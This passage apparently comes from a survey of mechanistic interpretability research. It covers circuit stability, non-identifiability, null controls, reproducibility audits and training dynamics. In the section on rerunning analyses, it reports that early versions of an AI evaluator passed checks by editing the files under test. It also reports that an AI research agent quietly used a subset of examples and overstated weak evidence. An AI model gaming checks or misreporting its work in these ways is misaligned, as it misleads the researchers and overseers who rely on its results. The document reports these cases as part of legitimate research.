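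To compare two circuits, researchers use the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 12, they contain 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different connections in total, so their overlap score is 12/28, or about 0.43. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no connections in common score 0.

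### A hundred resamples of the same data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were subject-verb agreement, completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year.

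They varied the data by bootstrapping it, generating new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, putting each prompt back before the next draw, so each dataset repeats some prompts and typically leaves out about 37% of the originals. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits and the circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

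| Change between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows cover slightly different tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. On the other two tasks, the overlaps average about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap does even worse by comparison.

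The overlap is low partly because a connection's effect depends heavily on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effects was often close to half their mean, and with EAP it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean. That is precise enough to pick out the strongest connections, but not to rank many weaker ones with similar averages. The search's cutoff falls among these weaker connections, so a slightly different mix of prompts can add or remove many of them.

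This doesn't explain why the bootstrap gives less overlap than new datasets do. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual connections fluctuate with the sample. But a bootstrap is meant to estimate how much results would vary between new datasets, so the two overlaps should be similar. On the name task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Some other difference between the experiments may account for part of the gap. Even if a circuit is stable, it doesn't explain much about the model if it is wrong about most prompts.

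Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers report a circuit as stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They call this threshold tentative. Two circuits of 20 connections would have to share at least 18 to pass. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed, with the same circuit every time. The next best had an average overlap of 0.69.

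### Changing the settings

Search settings can matter more than the data. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, keeping the data fixed. One configuration returned 28 connections with a circuit error of 0.19. Another returned 10 connections with an error of 0.20, and its overlap with the larger circuit was 0.086.

The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement, since the overlap between a circuit of 10 connections and one of 28 can't exceed 10/28, or 0.36. But the actual overlap of 0.086 means that they shared only 3 connections. The configurations differed in two settings. The larger circuit came from replacing activations with an average value and adding up the scores across prompts, while the smaller one came from replacing them with the corrupted value and taking the median score. A third configuration differed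 from the larger circuit's only in the replacement value. It returned 16 connections, and its overlap of 0.571 with the larger circuit implies that all 16 were in that circuit. The switch to the median therefore seems to have caused most of the disagreement.

Five of the seven configurations had a circuit error of 0.20, so a researcher could not use the error to decide which configuration to prefer. The measure may also be too crude to distinguish them. On the name task, a circuit with 3 connections and one with 12 both had an error of 0.69, which suggests that neither captured the behaviour.

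### Noise, or several right answers?

Circuits could be unstable because of noise or non-identifiability. Researchers could reduce noise by using more prompts or computing effects exactly. Non-identifiability would remain however much data they had, because several circuits fit the evidence equally well.

A model with a spare route illustrates the second problem. Suppose two connections carry the values a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is whichever is larger. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a has no measured effect, and the same is true of b. A search that scores connections one at a time would discard both, although together they carry the whole signal. A search that permanently removes connections as it goes would remove whichever it tested first and keep the other, because the output would then depend on it. The resulting circuit depends on the order of testing, and more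 prompts would not settle which circuit is right.

Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. For GPT-2 small, the overlap scores sometimes fell into separate clusters, as they would if the search were switching between a few distinct circuits. But a handful of connections near the cut-off could also produce this pattern.

In the earlier study *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed the noise by using networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

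Next they tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A group matched a step only if changing its neurons affected the output exactly as changing the step would affect the algorithm's result. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. By the usual standards of the field, the network therefore implemented both.

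As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the practical problem. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a separate circuit, so many of the 85 may be minor variations on each other. Choosing the smallest may not solve this, because Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one. The networks were also trained on very simple tasks. When the researchers trained them on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four. A language model has to fit far more behaviours into its weights, which may leave less room for alternatives, though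 it also has far more parts.

Whether the lack of a unique answer matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different entities but make identical predictions. A team that only wants to predict or control one model's behaviour could likewise use any circuit that works. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the model learned, and whether another model learned the same one, can't choose arbitrarily between two incompatible answers.

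### A common core under different circuits

Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from a list of random words, predicting D after reading a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again.

The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran a search on each set in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search algorithm, ACDC, tests each connection and removes it if doing so barely changes the output.

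In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two for different bands 0.366. Both averages are well below the proposed threshold of 0.8 for stability. Yet a circuit from one set of prompts had 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on another set from the same band. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band were not specialised for it. When the researchers added them to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the original band.

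The connections common to all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, which was already bad at the task. This would be expected if the model has spare routes, because requiring connections to appear in all five conditions excludes any route that even one search left out.

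The common core also makes sense as an explanation because it includes many of the previous-token heads and induction heads, which are the known mechanism for this kind of copying. In the largest model, it includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference between mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In the six models that they had confirmed used separate parts for the two rules, the overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

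This is good evidence that one mechanism can produce circuits with low overlap. A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave broadly similar results. Both tasks are simple, however, and in the largest Pythia model the circuits averaged 2.8% of 80,581 connections, or about 2,300, which is too many for anyone to read through. People can instead understand the summary in terms of previous-token and induction heads, which was also the most reproducible part.

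*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits made of features. The features that contributed to a model's representation of a concept varied between prompts, but the most predictive ones appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A random feature is a weak baseline, so this result shows that a core of recurring features exists, but not how much of the computation it covers.

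*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found less agreement between circuits. Across several tasks and search methods, it reports circuits that reproduce the behaviour with few connections but barely overlap. Even in a circuit for the name task with just three connections, none was indispensable. The two findings are compatible because Makou and colleagues mostly reran one algorithm, which may keep finding the same route through the model even if there are others. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish whether the model contains independent routes or the search produces different descriptions of the same one.

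### Level of detail

How similar two circuits look also depends on what researchers count. Many studies compare whole heads and MLPs, or test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each of its parts. Makou and colleagues found that this second practice raised the measured accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, because it restored connections that the search had removed. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits stay similar across model sizes, but their finding concerned heads and might look weaker at the level of connections.

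Comparing circuits by their large components can also produce agreement that means little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Removing an unrelated task's circuit damaged performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons in each example's circuit recurred across examples. A high overlap therefore needs a baseline, such as the overlap with an unrelated task's circuit or a null control.

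### When the model really does use different circuits

Circuits can also vary because the model uses different mechanisms for different variants of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on several variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants. The circuit worked in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant, which is strong evidence for two mechanisms. A search that averages over both variants would blend them into one circuit that may describe neither mechanism.

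Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used such differences to study how the model Gemma-2-2B adds. He divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by how many digits each of the two numbers had, from one to eight. To avoid an arbitrary cut-off, he kept the scores of all the roughly 79,000 connections and measured how similar their rankings were between pairs of subtasks.

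The subtasks fell into about five families when a rank correlation of at least 0.6 counted as similar. These were problems where both numbers had the same length, the lengths differed by one digit, the first number was longer, the second number was longer, or the second number had a single digit. The number of families depends on the threshold, ranging from one at 0.4 to one per subtask near 1. But a separate analysis that used no threshold produced similar groups.

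A person who understands addition knows that 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345 are the same problem, but Gemma's circuits for these two types of problem belonged to different families. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also changed its accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun suggests that unstable circuits may help cause such failures, but the evidence is a correlation, and harder problems could change both the circuit and the accuracy. Averaging over all 64 subtasks would have hidden the pattern.

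### Keeping only the stable parts

If a single search is unreliable, researchers can run many and keep what recurs. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches and a majority vote. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee.

The procedure starts with a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and deletes each one with a fixed probability, 60% in the main image experiments. It then runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest. After 1,000 rounds, it includes the parts that the searches selected more than 95% of the time, with an allowance for sampling error, and excludes those they rejected more than 95% of the time. It abstains on the remaining parts, which in practice leaves them out of the circuit.

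The guarantee is that the majority vote on each included or excluded part would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. With a deletion probability p and a voting threshold τ,

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph out of 50. A higher deletion probability strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer examples for each search. For some tasks in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.99, so the guarantee covers up to 59 changes. They had 100 prompts per task, so each search used only one prompt on average.

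To check that the procedure was repeatable, they ran it 40 times on each of 100 types of image. The average overlap between runs was 0.973. This is far above the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Here the seeds determined only which images the procedure deleted, and most of that randomness averages out over the 1,000 votes in each run. The network and the original images stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that a retrained network would have the same circuit. In language models, at least, attention heads often differ after retraining.

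The certified circuits were also smaller. On Greater-Than, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small had 1% of the model's connections, while the circuit from an ordinary search had 4%, and both answered every test prompt correctly. A smaller circuit is easier to study, so stability and interpretability improved together in this case. Caching intermediate results kept the running time for image circuits to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

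The accuracy figures for images look even better but are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, but the researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own category. A network that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles, so part of the improvement may come from a bias towards the expected answer.

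Voting handles noise much better than it handles non-identifiability. If a model has two equally good routes and the searches choose between them at random, the procedure will abstain on both and may leave out something the model needs. If the searches always pick the same route, the procedure will certify it and exclude the other, even though the model could use either.

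## How can other researchers check an explanation of a model?

Suppose a team reports that a circuit explains how a model does arithmetic. Other researchers can obtain the model and rerun the analysis. They can also run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the circuit, examine what the conclusion assumes, and use the explanation to predict something the team didn't test. These checks catch different mistakes, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

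### Getting the model and the tools

How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer releases.

| What the developer releases | Examples | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through a website or paid service | Claude, GPT-4 | Whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts |
| Finished weights | Gemma, Qwen | Also its features and circuits, and the effects of changing them |
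| Weights, checkpoints, training data and code | Pythia, Olmo 3, Olmicro | Also when a mechanism formed, and whether it forms again after retraining |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from partway through training. Pythia became one of the most widely used model families for research because it has many checkpoints, including one from before the first training step. But Pythia dates from 2023, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) points out that its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

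Ai2, a US non-profit research institute, released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern equivalent. It includes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, their data and code, and 1,707 checkpoints. It also includes the full training state, so researchers can resume a run from a checkpoint and change something. Ai2 provides only one model of each size, so researchers who want to compare different seeds would have to train the other models themselves. A university group could do this for the smallest model, whose main stage of training takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary through the text instead of using ordinary attention. A finding about attention heads in Pythia may therefore have no direct counterpart in Olmicro.

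Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similarly open family of larger models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma publish the finished weights but not all the training data. Full openness makes it possible to retrain a model of this size, but few outsiders could afford to. For an update in December 2025, Ai2 extended just one stage of the 32-billion-weight model's training by 21 days on 224 GPUs.

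Leading companies keep the weights of their best models private, so outsiders can't repeat some of the best-known findings in the field. These include the features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI found in GPT-4, and the mechanisms for planning and multi-step reasoning that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into investigating unwanted behaviour, including cases in which models attacked real computer systems. Outsiders can't rerun these analyses either, though the resulting explanations may be the ones that matter most for safety.

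Outsiders can still test the method on other models. Anthropic's researchers found the mechanisms in Haiku by circuit tracing, which they introduced in their online Transformer Circuits Thread. They train a transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs made of sparse features like those of an SAE. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph of the features that influenced one another and the answer. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph can show the steps that lead to "Austin".

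In May 2025, Anthropic released a free software library, circuit-tracer, that does this for open-weight models. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post by researchers at Anthropic and four other organisations, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings on small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The graphs were generally sensible but had missing pieces, and sometimes the transcoders missed so much of the computation that nobody could trace the circuit. Goodfire applied the method to the Greater-Than task in GPT-2, whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out by other means. Goodfire concluded that the method finds real structure, but saw hints that different sparse models may break up the same mechanism differently.

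All this is good evidence that circuit tracing works outside Anthropic, the company that invented it. It doesn't confirm what Anthropic reported about Haiku, and the small models often had less interesting behaviour to explain.

Shared tools also save other researchers a lot of work. Storing the activations of a 1-billion-weight Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, according to the joint post, so most people would rather not train their own transcoders. The website Neuronpedia hosts ready-made SAEs for many open models, including both sizes of Olmo 3, and lets anyone make attribution graphs in a browser. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models with up to 14 billion weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded service, remotely runs experiments on the activations of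 open models that are too large for a researcher's own computers.

A shared SAE makes an analysis easy to repeat exactly, because everyone uses the same dictionary. But it hides a source of variation, since a second SAE trained on the same model may lack a feature the analysis relies on.

### Rerunning the analysis

An analysis may not run even when other researchers have the materials. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research by running their code. Only ten were by people, each consisting of the code that accompanied a paper. An AI research agent produced the other 20, half by repeating established studies and half by investigating open questions, such as which circuits a model uses for sarcasm.

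The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, was also a group of AI agents, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It made three kinds of check:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether an agent that can't see the original report gets the same results.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for a new model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

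More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. A failure didn't necessarily mean that a project's findings were wrong, since a missing software package or needlessly repetitive code counted as one. A project also had to pass a check in three separate evaluations to be counted as passing it. The percentages are a poor guide to published papers because an AI agent produced two thirds of the projects.

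Some of the failures were serious, though. One human-written project lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another had a file too corrupted to open. In one of the AI agent's projects, a measure of how well a circuit matched the model was 0.66 in the report but 0.72 in the rerun, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative number means the circuit scored the wrong answer slightly higher than the right one.

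Three of the researchers also evaluated the projects by hand, using the same checklists. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these plus 51 others. It agreed with the human judgements more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it couldn't run the code. People took 2.2 hours per project on average. The agents usually took less than half an hour for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

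This is promising because reviewers rarely have time to run code. But only one person evaluated each project, so there was no second opinion on disagreements, and the evaluators had helped design the system. Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes justified a pass by editing the files they were supposed to be testing, so the researchers had to restrict their access.

Rerunning an experiment also repeats any flaw in its design. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, an AI agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. Even if the circuit's effect were the same in every rerun, it would not be evidence that this circuit matters more than any other.

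### Looking where there is nothing to find

One way to catch this is to compare a circuit with random parts of the same model. Researchers can go further with a null control, running the whole analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps like the ones DeGrave and colleagues made for X-rays. They replaced image networks' learned weights with random ones, and the maps could still look plausible, so a plausible look is not evidence that a map reflects anything the network learned.

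*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for most of the field's methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the emotions in the photographs.

The error came from running many tests without allowing for their number. Researchers often call a result significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Suppose they test 20 directions in each of a model's 12 layers, 240 tests in all, and none of the directions means anything. On average, 240 × 0.05 = 12 of them will still look significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/240, or about 0.0002.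 This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%.

To create an equivalent of the dead salmon study, the researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, also predicted the label better than chance.

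The Bonferroni correction would probably remove the correlations, which were weak. It's less help with probes, because a probe can do much better than chance on a random network for a real reason. The words in a review say a lot about whether it is favourable, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. The right question is therefore whether the trained model beats random networks, not whether it beats guessing. To answer it, researchers repeat the analysis on B randomised copies of the model and calculate

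p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained model, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If 4 of 100 copies match it, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.0495.

The researchers applied this test with 100 random copies to three well-known uses of probes:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies.
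- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Geography:** Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Before the first layer, the numbers that represent the words already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end the difference was clearly significant.

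In the geography result, the choice of null control determined what the test could measure. The random copies kept the trained model's numbers for each word, so the test could separate what the later layers contribute from the information already in those numbers. A comparison with fully random copies would have tested whether training had produced any geographical information at all. Other possible controls are shuffled labels or an early checkpoint.

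Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on copies of these models with random weights, and on Pythia's checkpoints from before training. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in various passages were the ones that activated the feature.

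In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap between trained and random versions of a model with one layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random numbers every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance, which indicates that the scoring method was working.

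This is probably because a feature can be easy to describe without being interesting. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, so a description such as "the word 'lemon'" was easy to get right. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests that they were becoming more abstract. The usual score didn't capture this difference between the models. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with random baselines routinely, and measuring how abstract the features are.

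Passing a null control supports only limited conclusions. If a probe does better on a trained model than on random copies, training made the information easier to read, but the model may not use it. A circuit that beats a random network may still be one of several that work equally well. Failing the control doesn't show that the information is absent. BERT's outer layers contain information about parts of speech, but a random network preserves about as much of it.

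### Stating the uncertainty and the assumptions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, and distinguishes four ways in which it can go wrong.

| Problem | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit changes when researchers resample the prompts | Report the variation and correct for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed type fits badly | Report how much it leaves unexplained |
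| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Do more varied experiments, or report all the explanations that fit |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, so researchers say the model computes it | Use null controls |

The random BERT example involved both estimation error and a mismatch between measurement and claim. Non-identifiability is harder to fix, but a different kind of experiment sometimes helps. In a model with a spare route, switching off only one of the two connections doesn't change the output. Switching both off and then turning them on one at a time does change it, which reveals what each connection does. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the possible explanations.

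Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on, as economists already do. For example, economists who claim that a training scheme raised people's wages have to explain why, without it, those who joined would have earned about as much as those who didn't.

The claim that a particular circuit in GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary depends on similar assumptions. The circuit has to include every route by which the model finds the right name, patching must not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the difference between the two names' scores has to measure the skill well. Lin and Liu say that the 2023 paper on this circuit didn't state these assumptions. A year later, other researchers showed that patching can produce the expected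 change in behaviour through a direction that the behaviour doesn't normally depend on.

Lin and Liu sum up the problem as "validation is not identification". A good score shows that an explanation is consistent with the experiment, but a rival explanation might have scored just as well. They ask researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports it.
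3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it's false, or say what result would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusions if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu picked ten papers from different branches of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight at least partly treated a good score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two. Only one person classified the papers, so these results show that prominent papers left out their assumptions, but not how common the problem is.

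A larger audit of 30 papers also found no sections on assumptions, but the two people who classified the papers read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. They also disagreed often, and the number of papers that substituted a score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering, so a method only has to work. Lin and Liu reply that researchers who hold this view can avoid causal language. Another objection is that the sections would become boilerplate. They answer that reviewers should tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, which is optimistic given how little time reviewers have. But the next team could use even a routine list of assumptions to decide what to test.

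### Exploring first, then predicting something new

A more important objection is that such requirements could slow exploration. In the opening essay of the joint post on circuit tracing, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that the mechanisms inside models are often too surprising to guess. They argue that researchers therefore need ways of "just looking at the data" with few assumptions, as naturalists did when they catalogued the beaks of finches. Targeted experiments come later, once researchers have a hypothesis to test.

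*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same exception for exploratory work, so the disagreement is about when exploration ends. The extra computation is a weak reason to skip null controls on probes, since 20 random copies are enough for a basic test and many controls take no more than one run of the model. It's a better reason to skip them for SAEs, because each random copy needs its own SAE. But someone who looks through thousands of features and publishes the most striking one has in effect run thousands of tests. The simplest safeguard is to check the explanation on prompts, models or experiments that weren't used to find it.

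In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used their descriptions of neurons to predict when the neurons would fire, with random directions as a baseline. They conclude that neurons are more predictable than most of the field had assumed. This tests whether a description fits a neuron, which is easier than predicting what the whole model will do. Tests on new models can also be shallow. MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether a second model's early layers had the same general function, which the human evaluators considered too little.

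A successful prediction doesn't always support an explanation. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the test scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's score of 56.5 to within 0.3 points, without explaining how the models work. A prediction supports a particular mechanism only when it would probably fail if that mechanism were wrong.

Different methods have produced different explanations of how language models add. Some researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Attribution graphs for the same task show features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for a certain combination of inputs. The joint post suggests that transcoders preserve the information in a model's activations but break up their geometry. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so it can show how the model works out 57 +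 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

A model could give the right sums whether it represents numbers as points on a helix or as separate entries in a table, so its answers alone don't show which explanation is correct. Researchers could instead fit the helix without using the number 40, calculate where 40 should lie, and substitute that value for the model's representation of 39. If the model then answered as if it had been given 40, that would be evidence for the helix, because a table of separate entries gives no reason to expect that result.

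## Can the history of a training run explain why models differ?

Most interpretability research examines finished models. It can show how a model computes an answer, but rarely why training produced that computation and not another. Biderman and colleagues argue that ignoring training can mislead researchers. For example, some neurons in image networks respond to a single category of picture. These neurons make the networks perform worse, which later work explained by showing that they are left over from an early stage of training. Their selectivity had once made them look like a good starting point for understanding the networks.

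Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict the outcome of training, intervene in it, and eventually design it. For example, language models can memorise some passages of their training text and repeat them word for word. Checkpoints of a Pythia model predicted what the finished model would memorise better than smaller finished models did, though still not well enough. A developer who noticed a model starting to memorise private text could intervene by changing the data during the run.

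Designing a model to behave in a chosen way is the goal furthest from being reached. Suppose a developer wants women to make up the same share of the engineers an image generator draws as they do of engineers in the United States. Matching that share in the training pictures isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that produces it in the generated images.

### The changing role of induction heads

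Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, such as a repeated name. Researchers know their training history better than that of almost any other mechanism.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads do much more than copy. It linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its weights. Much of the evidence was that induction heads formed abruptly, early in training, just as the models became better at using context. The paper measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, removing the heads reduced this difference.

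Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model should answer "slow". Copying doesn't help, because "slow" isn't in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of the heads that matter for such tasks don't behave like induction heads on repeated random text. The combined output of the important heads, called a function vector, seems to represent the task. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model carry out the task without useful examples.

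Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

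The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads overlapped by at most about 15%, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But function-vector heads also tended to score fairly high as induction heads, and vice versa, so removing one kind could partly remove the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the best function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm to learning from examples as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm.

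On the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. The earlier finding therefore concerned a different ability with the same name, and was not simply wrong.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. A researcher would therefore have labelled many of the heads differently at step 1,000 than at the end of training.

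Induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead take on extra tasks, which lowers their induction scores, but that explanation fits the evidence less well because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm. As a better test, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

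A model can also lose an ability during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that the models could predict either from the prompt or from facts stored in their weights. The models first learned to use the prompt, then lost this ability and relied on their weights, while their training error kept falling. Two models could therefore differ just because one team trained for longer, and neither team could tell from the training error what had changed.

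### Runs that fall into groups

Runs of the same length differ too, and sometimes they form distinct groups. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the same BERT weights, and the seed determined only the order of the data and the starting weights of a new final layer.

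To compare two models, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights:

mixed weights = α × model A + (1 − α) × model B

They then measured the error for values of α between 0 and 1. If the error rises between two good models, a barrier separates them. A model with a single weight w and an error of (w² − 1)² shows how this can happen. Both w = 1 and w = −1 give an error of 0, but their average, w = 0, gives an error of 1. Training that reduces the error in small steps ends at w = 1 if it starts at w = 0.1, and at w = −1 if it starts at w = −0.1.

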